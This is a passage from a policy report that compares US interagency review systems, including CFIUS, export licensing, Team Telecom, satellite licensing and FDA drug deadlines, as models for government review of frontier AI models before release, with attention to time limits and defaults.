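These figures don't mean that agencies object to almost everything, because the Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). Most orders cover work by the government or its contractors, and none of the new orders in fiscal 2024 applied to a private inventor. The Navy, which sponsored 168 of those new orders, may have good reason to keep its own weapons research secret for decades. Outsiders can't read the applications,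 so they can't tell how many orders are mistakes.

There is better evidence that orders can outlast their purpose. The House committee describes a company that made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 military aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application remained in force until February 1975.

An order expires after a year unless the agency that asked for it decides the national interest still requires the order. An inventor can ask the Patent Office to lift an order, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision, according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The office expects only about five petitions a year. After a refusal, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor considers success unlikely, because applicants may not know why the agency objected.

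In 1978 NSA used this power against a cheap voice scrambler that three engineers in Seattle planned to sell. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes NSA's history of the case. Two of the agency's directorates thought secrecy was unnecessary, and an official in one pointed out that the technique was already public. A third wanted a secrecy order. NSA's director, Bobby Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security" and requested one. The government lifted the order that October after protests and wide press coverage, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

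A veto over a frontier model would probably not last as long as most secrecy orders, because a large AI company can lobby the White House and millions of customers notice when its product disappears. Fable 5 returned in 19 days. But a smaller developer might have as little influence as a private inventor, especially if the agency kept its reasons secret. Secrecy orders expire after a year, but this gives inventors little protection because the agency that wanted the order also decides whether to renew it. An agency that vetoes an AI model should have to present its evidence to an outside official with a security clearance, who would decide whether the block continues.

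## Committees that must agree: foreign investment and export licences

A defence agency can keep an invention secret without persuading any other agency, but several departments jointly review foreign takeovers and sensitive exports, under rules for handling disagreements. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews takeovers and tries to reach consensus. The Commerce Department licenses exports after consulting other departments, which can appeal if they disagree with the result. For decades, both systems have handled cases that divide security agencies from economic ones, which makes them the closest American precedents for a shared review of frontier models.

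### A takeover, step by step

Treasury chairs CFIUS. The other permanent members are the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The Director of National Intelligence takes part without a vote. Other departments join when a case concerns them, as Agriculture does for farmland.

A foreign company that agrees to buy an American maker of radar chips may have to file with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Filing is voluntary for most deals, but the law requires it for some investments in critical technology and some by foreign governments. CFIUS can review a deal that nobody filed, even after it has closed, and the president can order the buyer to sell. Companies with sensitive deals therefore have good reason to file. Once CFIUS clears a deal, the deal has a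 "safe harbor", which means the government will not reopen it unless, for example, the companies gave false information or seriously broke an agreement.

The companies usually start with a draft notice. In 2025 officials took an average of about five business days to comment on a draft and three to accept a formal notice, according to CFIUS's annual report to Congress. The 45-day review starts only when they accept the notice, so it doesn't include the time spent preparing it.

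Treasury normally picks another member to co-lead the case, in this example probably Defense, because it buys radar. The Director of National Intelligence has 30 days to write a threat assessment of the buyer but makes no recommendation about the deal. The two lead agencies combine the assessment with what they know about the chip maker in an analysis of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

Threat means the buyer's intention and ability to do harm. Vulnerability is whatever would let the buyer do it, such as the company being the only supplier of a part for a fighter aircraft. Consequence is the damage to national security if the buyer exploited the vulnerability. If a hostile government bought a bakery, the threat might be serious, but there would be little to exploit. The military would be vulnerable if a friendly investor bought the only supplier of the aircraft part, but there would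 be little reason to expect harm.

If any member still thinks after 45 days that the deal threatens national security, CFIUS opens an investigation of up to 45 more days, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. CFIUS can then clear the deal, negotiate or impose conditions, or send it to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision. Only the president can prohibit a deal. The official time limits add up to at most 120 days.

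Conditions usually take the form of a mitigation agreement. The buyer of the chip maker might promise to keep the designs away from its foreign staff, manufacture in the United States, accept a government-approved director, and continue supplying the Pentagon for a fixed period. Agreements from 2025 include all these kinds of terms, along with separate computer networks and outside audits. Treasury and at least one other member monitor the company through reports and inspections.

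CFIUS also has a short form, called a declaration, which it must answer within 30 days. Companies filed 140 of these in 2025. CFIUS cleared 92 and asked for a full notice in 36 cases.

### Withdrawing and filing again

The annual report covers the full notices, and the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) compares the refiling rates.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices filed | 233 | 209 | 207 |
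| Investigations opened | 128 | 116 | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 57 | 49 | 61 |
| Share of notices withdrawn and refiled | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Presidential decisions | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Companies withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven of them because CFIUS could not find adequate conditions or the companies would not accept the ones it proposed. CFIUS applied mitigation measures or conditions to 25 notices and cleared 15 of those after reaching an agreement.

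In most withdrawals, CFIUS had told the companies that their deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's terms. Refiling restarts the review. The companies formally choose to do this, but a company with two weeks left and an unresolved objection can either ask for more time or let CFIUS send the case to the president, and few would choose the second option. The deadline therefore puts more pressure on the companies than on the agencies.

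Refiling also makes reviews look shorter in the official figures than they are. The median case that went to investigation took 91 days in 2025, but a deal refiled once counts as two notices. The figures also leave out days when a government shutdown stopped the clock. Three shutdowns affected cases filed in 2025, stopping the clock for more than 120 days in total.

Presidents decided only nine of the 2,263 cases that companies filed from 2016 to 2025. A serious objection usually leads to new terms, a second filing or an abandoned deal long before the president has to choose, so the small number of presidential decisions doesn't show that the agencies nearly always approved. Companies withdrew 24% of notices during the investigation stage in the same period.

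### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

In December 2023, Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel for about $14 billion. Japan is a close American ally, so few people thought the buyer wanted to harm the United States. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale, and in March 2024, before CFIUS had reviewed it, President Biden said U.S. Steel should stay in American ownership. U.S. Steel has its headquarters in Pennsylvania, a swing state in that November's presidential election.

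CFIUS told Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel in August 2024 that their deal could reduce American steel production and so endanger supplies for transport and other important industries. The companies refiled in September, which moved the deadline past the election. According to press reports, the Trade Representative's office opposed the deal, while the Pentagon and the State Department were much less worried. CFIUS could not agree on whether the companies' promises were enough, and on 23 December it sent the case to Biden without a recommendation. Biden prohibited the deal on 3 January 2025, a few days after Nippon Steel reportedly offered the government a veto over cuts in U.S. Steel's production capacity.

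The companies sued, arguing that the case had been decided for political reasons. In April President Trump, who had also opposed the deal during the campaign, ordered CFIUS to review it again and report each member's position and reasons. On 13 June Trump allowed the sale on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, and it closed five days later. The companies promised about $11 billion of investment by 2028 and gave the government a "golden share" that lets it veto moves such as relocating the headquarters from Pittsburgh or sending production abroad. CFIUS lists a mitigation agreement from a new review of a deal that a president had prohibited in 2025; it doesn't name the companies, but the description fits U.S. Steel.

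The case took 18 months instead of the 120 days in the rules, and two presidents reached opposite results on largely the same facts. The consensus rule was only partly to blame, because Biden had taken a position before the committee finished its work. But because the members could not settle their split by vote, they reported their disagreement to the president instead of advising him. If they had voted, Biden could still have prohibited the deal, but the majority's view would have been on record.

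An AI review could easily produce a similar case. If Commerce and Treasury wanted a model released and NSA and Energy did not, a committee that needed consensus would send the choice to the president, who might already have praised or attacked the developer in public. If each agency first gave its position in writing, as Trump asked in the second U.S. Steel review, the president would at least know which objections came from the agencies with relevant expertise.

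### The 2026 reforms

Treasury is trying to make CFIUS faster without changing its powers. Since mid-2025 it has been testing a Known Investor Program, which collects routine information from frequent buyers before they have a deal to file. In September 2026 Treasury expected to introduce the fast track in 2027 (Fitzgerald, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, 2026). Companies can also use a new form on the committee's website to ask for a consultation before filing. The answers don't bind CFIUS, according to Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026).

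CFIUS has also reportedly adopted an internal "shot clock" that sends slow decisions up to more senior officials. Treasury hasn't published the rule, so companies can't hold anyone to it. In 2025 Treasury, which chairs the committee, set up its own technical office of scientists and engineers to study the businesses involved, even though Defense and Energy were already members.

A known-developer programme would suit frontier AI, because the same few companies will file repeatedly. A developer could describe once how it guards its weights, screens its staff and monitors customers, and then report only changes. In foreign investment review, a buyer's ownership and history remain relevant from one deal to the next, but a developer's good record doesn't show what its new model can do. The programme should therefore reduce paperwork without reducing the testing of new models.

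Early consultation would be even more useful, because problems are cheaper to fix at that stage. Reviewers of nuclear-powered spacecraft start soon after the conceptual design for the same reason.

### An export licence, step by step

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell a factory in Southeast Asia a precision machine tool that could also make missile parts. The company applies for a licence from BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau. State, Defense and Energy may each review the application, although a department can tell Commerce that it doesn't want to see certain types. *Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995) set a time limit for every step.

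| Step | Days allowed | Day reached at the latest |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the Operating Committee's chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| A dissenting department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
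| Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A dissenting department may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, the order's limit for resolving an application or referring it to the president. The clock stops while the applicant supplies missing information, or while officials check the foreign buyer or seek assurances from its government. Unlike in a CFIUS case, the president has no deadline.

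A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If it doesn't do this within 30 days, the order treats it as having no objection to Commerce's decision. Defense therefore can't hold up the sale of the machine tool by ignoring the application or by saying only that it is uncomfortable with the sale.

The Operating Committee brings together civil servants from the four departments, but its chair, a Commerce employee, decides alone. The applicant can present information in person at an open session, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)*. An appeal goes first to assistant secretaries and then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and both groups decide by majority vote. The first appeal needs the signature of a Senate-confirmed official, and later appeals need a letter from the head of the department.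 A junior official who wants to appeal must therefore persuade a superior that the case merits it.

Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, explains the design in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. Civil servants apply existing rules to the facts, much as a judge would, while political officials settle cases where the policy is unclear. A department that thinks a rule is wrong is supposed to try to change it instead of fighting it case by case.

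Kim writes that departments traditionally disputed only about 1% of applications, and that 5 to 10% of the chair's decisions were appealed to the assistant secretaries. At those rates, the roughly 30,500 applications that BIS processed in 2025 would have led to about 300 disputes and 15 to 30 appeals. The actual numbers may be higher. Disputes multiplied after new controls on the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC in 2019 and 2020, because the new rules didn't make clear which exports officials should approve.

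### The fight over the chair

Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee want to take the decision away from the chair. The committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) accuses BIS of routinely ignoring the national security agencies. Commerce both promotes and controls exports, and it has the chair as well as a vote. The assistant secretaries can overrule the chair on appeal, but a two-two tie leaves the chair's decision in place, so if the chair has sided with Commerce, the department needs only one ally to win.

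The law already allows the Operating Committee to decide some disputes by majority, including those over satellites and emerging technology. In March 2024 the House passed H.R. 6602, which would have required a majority vote in those cases and for exports to Russia and to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The chair would have decided only if the members could not reach a majority. The bill did not become law.

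The evidence for the bill was weaker than its sponsor claimed. In the debate reproduced in Congressional Record's *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process* (2024), Rep. Rich McCormick said that the chair ignored everybody else's objections 60% of the time. In the House report that the figure comes from, 60% is the increase in decisions made without consensus between fiscal 2017 and 2019, as Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach* correctly states. A rise from 5% to 8% of decisions would be a 60% increase. McCormick's other figure is more relevant: in more than 10% of cases, the chair apparently took a position that only one other member supported. Kim had written in 2021, before the House report came out, that the vast majority of recent decisions followed unanimous recommendations, and that the chair departed from Defense's advice when the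 facts or the rules did not support it. Kim was defending Kim's own decisions, but both statements can be true.

Rep. Susan Wild supported the bill for a different reason. Any of the four departments could block an approval or a denial by escalating it, and Wild expected a majority rule to reduce escalations. A department that loses before the chair can keep appealing for up to 37 more days before the case reaches the president, which amounts to a temporary veto.

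Some lawmakers would give the other departments more power over export rules. Baird (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed letting State, Defense or Energy submit a new rule to the cabinet-level board, which would normally vote within 30 days. Commerce would have to start writing any rule that won a majority. A similar procedure could be a safeguard for frontier models if one agency controlled the capability threshold. NSA, for example, could usually revise the threshold alone, but another agency could force a vote if it thought the threshold was missing dangerous models.

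### Information and conditions

Agencies struggle to make joint decisions when they can't all see the same information. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in *Export Controls* (2025) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept some of its reports on foreign buyers on a classified site that few people in the other departments could open. Energy officials did not always know that a report existed. Reviewers sometimes recommended denying a licence just to start the dispute process, because BIS then had to give them more information.

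Defense officials also identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing this for five of the licences and said the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the sale. Its explanation may be right, but Defense found out about the removals only when it looked up the old licences while reviewing new ones.

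The lead agency in an AI review could do the same things. It would receive the developer's file first, write the final letter, and talk to the company every day. Every reviewing agency should therefore get the full test results on the same day as the lead agency, and see the final conditions before the company does.

### The licensing backlog

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 62 days to process an export licence application in 2025, up from 60 in 2024 and 38 in 2023, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren contrasts the 2025 figure with the 2023 one. The comparison is accurate, but nearly all of the increase came in 2024, before the current administration took office. BIS points out that 62 days is well under the 90-day limit and that a 43-day shutdown slowed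 its work.

Exporters describe much longer waits. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days and 33% reported more than 300. Only 31 companies, mostly in the semiconductor business, gave substantive answers, so the results don't represent all exporters. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) found applications that had been pending for one to two years. Most of the companies said that similar applications used to take one to three months.

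Both sets of figures can be right. The official average covers only applications that BIS has finished, so one that has sat untouched for a year doesn't affect it. BIS also finished about 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023. If it finished the easy ones and left the hard ones waiting, the average would look reasonable even while semiconductor companies waited for most of a year.

Disagreement between departments doesn't seem to have started the 2025 slowdown in export licensing. BIS began pausing many reviews around 5 February, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). One industry official with more than two decades of experience said they had never seen reviews stop like that. The pause lasted for months, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. BIS also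 lost about a fifth of its staff, by Warren's account.

The order treats the Defense Department's silence as agreement if it is slow to respond, but has no remedy for delay by the Commerce Department. If Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets 90 days pass, the exporter gets neither a licence nor an automatic hearing before a higher official. In the US-China Business Council's survey, 30% of respondents thought that BIS largely or moderately kept to its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for the other export-control agencies.

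The rules for the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence, are better in this respect. A committee from the same departments must vote on a proposed change within 30 days unless all its members agree to wait. If there is no majority by the deadline, the case automatically moves up a level, according to the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces. An AI review could use the same rule, so that a case delayed by the lead agency would go to more senior officials.

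### Who gains from delay

| | CFIUS | Export licences |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | Treasury, with another member | Commerce |
| How agencies decide | Consensus | Chair decides, then majority votes on appeal |
| If a reviewing agency is silent | The case usually waits | Counts as no objection |
| Final decision | President, within 15 days | President, with no deadline |
| Time limit on paper | 120 days | 90 days |
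| How cases overrun it | Withdrawal and refiling; shutdowns | Commerce misses the deadline; pauses in the clock |
| After approval | Closed, with narrow exceptions | Licence expires, and Commerce can revoke it |

Delay in a CFIUS case helps opponents of the deal, because loans and share prices change while the companies wait, and a rival bidder may try again. An agency that wants tougher conditions can hold out because the companies will probably refile. Requiring consensus prevents other agencies from outvoting a specialist agency, but it also lets any member hold out over something minor.

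Export licensing gives the reviewing departments less to gain by waiting. They must answer in writing within 30 days, and a more senior official must sign each successive appeal. A specialist department can still be outvoted, but only after it has argued its case to increasingly senior officials, who generally know more about politics than the department's engineers but less about missiles.

The export procedure is the better starting point for frontier models, but it needs one change. An agency that objects within its own field, such as Energy on nuclear weapons, should be able to take the case directly to the top officials, without first being overruled by a chair from another department. The release would wait a few days for their decision, so that they could consider the agency's warning without letting the agency block the release indefinitely.

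The full 90 days would be too long for companies that release a new model every few months. Cutting every step to a third of its length would fit the process into the 30 days of access that Executive Order 14409 allows before trusted partners get a model. The agencies would then have only ten days to test the model and write their recommendations. They could manage that for a slightly improved version of a model they already knew, but for a new one they would have to start during training.

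Disputes would also be more common than in export licensing. The 1% rate comes from a system that handles tens of thousands of applications, most of them for familiar goods under settled rules. Kim's experience with Huawei suggests that departments disagree most when the technology or the policy is new, and both are usually new for a frontier model. A committee that reviewed 30 models a year might disagree about ten of them. The senior officials would need to meet regularly, and the lead agency would need to publish what each decision meant for the next model.

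### A deal happens once, a model keeps changing

CFIUS can give a safe harbor because what it approves usually changes little afterward. Once Nippon Steel owns U.S. Steel, the government knows who the owner is and what the company makes. A model can become more dangerous without its developer lying or breaking a promise, because users get around its safeguards or connect it to better tools. Within days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon's researchers reported their technique for getting past its safeguards. A safe harbor on CFIUS's terms would have prevented the government from acting on such a report even if it had revealed a serious new danger.

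An export licence is a better model for the approval. It covers particular goods for a particular buyer, it normally expires after four years, and Commerce can revise, suspend or revoke it. Approval of an AI model could likewise cover a stated version, with stated safeguards and tools, and last perhaps six months. The agencies could reopen the case when they had new evidence of danger, but they should have to put that evidence in writing, because developers would reasonably want protection against officials who changed their minds for no reason.

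Both older systems also examine a known recipient. CFIUS can investigate Nippon Steel, and BIS can send someone to inspect the factory that ordered the machine tool. A model on general release has millions of users, and no agency can investigate them all. But the export method fits the trusted-partner stage. When Lutnick let Mythos 5 return in June 2026, it went to a list of named institutions, and State, Defense and Energy could have reviewed such a list within days.

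For general release, the agencies would need to adapt CFIUS's three-part analysis. A hacking test measures what the model could do for an attacker. Intelligence agencies would have to judge which attackers want that help and can't already get it from a cheaper model. CISA and Treasury would have to estimate how many hospitals and banks have the weaknesses the model finds, and how quickly those institutions could fix them. Two models with the same test score could then deserve different treatment if one arrived after the banks had fixed their software.

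Mitigation agreements would transfer fairly well to AI models, since a developer can promise to keep a filter running or to limit the model's most dangerous functions to vetted customers. Monitoring compliance would be harder, because a developer may change its filter several times a week, while a CFIUS monitor can check once a year that a server is still in Virginia. Government monitors would need live access to the company's test results, and staff who could tell an ordinary update from one that weakened the safeguards.

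## Time limits and what happens when they pass

An agency can hold up a release just by not answering, and how long it can do so depends on the time limit. The rules need to set the number of days, what starts and pauses the count, whether agencies work in turn or at once, and the default, meaning what happens if the limit passes with no decision.

### Starting and pausing the count

The time limit can run from the day a company files or from the day officials accept the file as complete. Waiting for a complete file protects testers from a company that hands over a half-working model and waits for the deadline to pass. But officials can then delay the start by asking one more question, so a review that took 60 days can appear in the statistics as 30. Foreign investment reviews have this weakness. A simple remedy is to give officials a few working days to list what is missing, and to treat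 the file as complete if they don't respond.

The White House order of June counts its 30 days back from the company's planned release to trusted partners, a date the company chooses. If the company gives testers working access a week late and doesn't move the release, they have 23 days. The order doesn't provide for a pause or an extension.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, instead of early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). Tests on a nearly finished model apply to what customers will get. But a company that learns of a problem a month before launch will probably add a filter, because retraining would take too long. Agencies could look at an early checkpoint without starting the count, which would save the 30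 days for the final version.

Nolan also reports that submitted models stay in high-security environments during the review, with limits on access for the developer's own employees. If so, the company loses some use of its best model as well as sales with each day of review, which gives it another reason to want a short review or to stay out of a voluntary one.

Pausing the clock is reasonable when testers need something only the company can supply, but pausing it to wait for a colleague or another agency defeats the purpose of a time limit. The rules could allow a pause only for a named missing item, end it on the day the company answers, and require the lead agency to publish both the calendar days a review took and the days counted toward the limit.

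### Working in turn or at once

Suppose three agencies each take 20 days on average to review a model, and their times follow an exponential distribution. Most reviews are then fairly short, a few drag on, and a review still open on day 40 is as likely to end the next day as one still open on day 4. If the agencies work in turn, the reviews take 60 days on average. If they all start together, the first to finish takes 20/3 days on average, the next takes 20/2 days more, and the last takes another 20, for a total of about 37 days.

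With *x* as the time limit divided by 20, the chance that all three finish in time is:

In turn: 1 − e⁻ˣ(1 + x + x²/2)

At once: (1 − e⁻ˣ)³

| Time limit | All three finish, working in turn | All three finish, working at once |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 13% |
| 30 days | 19% | 47% |
| 90 days | 83% | 97% |

Agencies that review a model at the same time are more than twice as likely to meet a 30-day limit as agencies that review it one after another, but they would still miss it more often than not. To have a 90% chance of finishing on time, they would need about 67 days if they worked simultaneously, or 106 if they worked in turn.

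Real reviews won't follow this distribution exactly, because every test takes some minimum time and people speed up as a deadline approaches. The calculation also assumes that each agency has its own staff. If all three depend on the same few engineers to set up the model, starting together saves much less time.

The one advantage of having agencies work in turn is that an early result can make later work unnecessary. If a two-day test shows that a model is no better at biology than last year's models, the health agencies can skip their review. A review could therefore begin with a short common test, after which all the relevant specialists would receive the model on the same day.

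### From 90 days to 30

The draft order that President Trump was due to sign in May 2026 gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Many AI companies wanted less time because models develop so fast, according to Gold's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. They pushed for 14 days, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*, although the lobbying firm BGR (2026) attributes that figure only to "some industry officials". Trump called off the signing, saying the order "could've been a blocker", and signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut a minor win for the industry because little else in the order had changed.

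A month earlier, Ball and Frazier (2026) had proposed in *Kicking the Tires* that CAISI test models during the two or three weeks before general release. The order's 30-day period ends earlier, before the trusted-partner stage.

A 90-day window would have been too long for the pace of releases. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general release on 9 July and released Astra to its first outside organisations on 3 September, 56 days later. To give the government 90 days with Astra, OpenAI would have had to deliver it around 5 June, three weeks before the partners received GPT-5.6. A 30-day window would have required delivery by 4 August, and a 14-day window by 20 August.

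A longer review window gives testers more calendar time for each model, but the same number of testers have to divide their attention among more models. If developers submit 30 models a year and each stays under review for the full window, the government has on average about seven at once with a 90-day window (30 × 90/365), two or three with a 30-day window, and about one with a 14-day window.

Staff were scarce when Trump signed the order. For cyber hiring, the order relies on the Tech Force, a federal programme for recruiting technologists. The programme had hired ten people in about six months, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The administration had also proposed large cuts at CISA, one of the three agencies in charge. A security specialist quoted in SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day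 review period* warned of a framework "ambitious on paper but thin operationally".

### Team Telecom and foreign-owned networks

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses companies that carry phone calls and data between the United States and other countries. When an applicant has substantial foreign ownership, the FCC asks the security agencies for advice. For years, an informal group from the departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security, known as Team Telecom, gave that advice with no deadline. FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly told Congress in 2018 that the group's repeated requests for information substantially delayed applications, according to *President Creates Regime for Federal Review of Foreign Telecom Transactions*.

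China Mobile's application is the slowest well-known case. The state-owned company's American subsidiary applied in September 2011, the agencies recommended refusal in July 2018, and the FCC refused in May 2019. China Mobile could not start the service without a licence, so the network was protected throughout the wait of almost eight years.

Companies that already had licences benefited from Team Telecom's slowness. In June 2020 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Threats to U.S. Networks*, a report on Chinese state-owned carriers that had operated in the United States since the early 2000s. Team Telecom had signed a security agreement with China Telecom's American subsidiary in 2007 but visited its premises only twice in more than a decade. It had no security agreement with China Unicom's American subsidiary. The investigators blamed a tiny staff and a lack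 of formal authority. Because Team Telecom's reviews had no deadline, no one had to make a decision, and a new applicant was in effect refused while existing carriers kept operating.

In April 2020 Trump turned the group into a formal committee chaired by the Attorney General. His *Executive Order Establishing the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation* allows 120 days for an initial review and, if ordinary conditions can't deal with the risk, 90 more for a second assessment. The Director of National Intelligence must deliver a threat assessment within the first 30 days of the initial review. If members can't agree, they vote, and the Attorney General breaks ties.

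The 120 days begin only when the chair decides that the applicant has fully answered the committee's questions. If the applicant then ignores a further question, the committee can extend the period or recommend that the FCC dismiss the application. Refusals and unusual conditions take longer. Other departments get 21 days to object, and officials get up to 30 days, counted from the same start, to settle any objection. The president must then get at least 15 days' notice before the FCC is told. Including the time allowed for passing on messages, these steps can add about two months. The order sets no penalty or automatic result if the committee misses a deadline.

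The telecommunications law firm HWG (2020) immediately warned that the new periods contained "significant discretion and loopholes". A later case supports this. In August 2020 Google and Facebook applied to run an undersea cable from the United States to Taiwan and the Philippines, after dropping plans for a link to Hong Kong that the committee opposed. The committee recommended approval, with security conditions, in December 2021, nearly 16 months after the application and more than twice the 210 days. It may still have met its official limits, because the count started late.

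The China Mobile case would be harder to repeat under the new rules. The FCC has since adopted standard questions that applicants answer at the start, which removes one cause of delay. The committee can also reopen old licences by majority vote. Within a week of the order, security agencies recommended revoking China Telecom's licence, and the FCC did so in October 2021.

In the cable case, the FCC gave Google temporary permission in April 2020 to use the Taiwan section for six months while the agencies were still reviewing the earlier application. Agencies could similarly let a limited group of customers use a hosted frontier model while testers finish their work.

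### Imaging satellites and what others already sell

A private American company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, to photograph the Earth from space. NOAA consults the Defense and State departments and the intelligence agencies, which worry that pictures could reveal troops or secret sites. A 1992 law gives the government 120 days to decide. If it has not decided by then, it must tell the applicant which issues remain and how to resolve them, but the applicant still has no licence.

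That duty to explain didn't prevent long waits, especially for new kinds of sensor or sharper images. DigitalGlobe, then the leading American imaging company, waited about a year before Commerce let it sell sharper pictures in June 2014. Foreign companies were meanwhile launching their own satellites, so when Washington refused an American company permission to sell a picture, buyers could increasingly get one from a foreign company.

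NOAA first proposed to sort satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups. After companies objected, its 2020 rule sorted them by whether comparable pictures were already available. A satellite goes in tier 1 if its pictures would be substantially the same as those available from sources outside NOAA's control, such as foreign companies. It goes in tier 2 if only other American licensees offer comparable pictures, and in tier 3 if nobody does. The rule also cut the time limit from 120 days to 60, counted from a complete application.

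Tier 1 satellites operate under few conditions. Satellites in the other tiers must be able to limit imaging when the government orders it, for example during a war. NOAA can also add special temporary conditions in tier 3. These last one year at first and ordinarily no more than three, and an agency that wants to keep one in place must keep justifying it. In August 2023 NOAA announced that it was removing 39 of these temporary conditions.

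NOAA made the shorter limit realistic by giving the agencies less to decide. They no longer had to debate the danger of pictures that a foreign government could buy elsewhere. AI reviewers could likewise give a short review to any model that adds nothing significant to what anyone can already download.

Satellite pictures are easier to compare than AI models because two pictures with the same resolution are close substitutes. Models with the same hacking score may still differ greatly in their ability in biology or in how long they can work unsupervised. Testers would therefore have to compare a model with its rivals in each field, and a match in one field should shorten only that part of the review.

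### Drug deadlines and user fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers the best evidence on how deadlines affect the quality of decisions. By the early 1990s companies often waited more than two years for the agency to review a new drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, they agreed to pay fees for more reviewers, and the FDA committed to time targets. It now aims to review 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. For most truly new drugs, these periods begin after a 60-day check that the file is complete. A major addition to the file late in the review can extend the target by three months.

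If the FDA misses a target, the drug still needs approval before it can be sold. The FDA can also meet a target by sending the company a letter listing what is wrong, instead of approving the drug. The fees seem to have worked as intended, since the Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

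In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked whether the targets had also led to worse decisions. They found that FDA approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline, then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

The odds that a drug later left the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the last-minute group. The odds were 4.4 times as high for a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, and 3.3 times as high for the maker discontinuing at least one form of the drug. The withdrawal figure is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8, so the effect could be modest or very large.

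FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors, including some misclassified drugs, and that the FDA's own records showed no reliable link. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and maintained that last-minute approvals still had more safety problems. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which Carpenter and other co-authors published in 2012, again found more withdrawals and safety warnings among drugs approved just before a deadline.

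Pressure to finish probably caused some of the extra problems with drugs approved just before the deadline, although the disputed data don't show how much. Even with perfect data, the difficulty of the reviews could be another explanation, because drugs with confusing trial results take longer to review and are more likely to be unfinished when the deadline approaches. But if difficulty explained the whole difference, drugs approved after the deadline should do at least as badly, and Carpenter's comparison group, which had fewer problems, included those drugs.

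This pressure would be much greater for AI testers, because they would have 30 days instead of ten months and the developer would already have told customers when to expect the model. A decision-maker should know which tests the staff finished in the last few days and which they dropped, since those would be the obvious ones to run or repeat after release.

User fees could pay for more testers. A drug company pays more than $4 million to file an application with new clinical data. If the government charged $1 million for each of 30 frontier models a year, it would raise three times CAISI's annual budget, from companies that could easily afford it. But the evaluator would depend on the industry it tests for money. Developers would also have less reason to pay than drug companies do, because a drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA has finished reviewing it.

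### Release or refusal by default

The June order gives officials no power to delay a model, so the default is release. But Commerce can still use export controls, so a developer whose 30 days have passed can't be sure that the government won't intervene. A written notice on day 30 that the government has no objection, or has not finished its review, would at least reduce that uncertainty.

The choice of default matters most when the evaluator is short of staff. Suppose three agencies review each of 30 models a year, working at the same time and taking 20 days each on average. About 16 reviews would be unfinished on day 30, and they would need another 23 days on average. If 5% of models are dangerous, release by default would let out about 0.8 dangerous models a year before their reviews were finished. Refusal by default would hold those back, along with about 15 safe ones.

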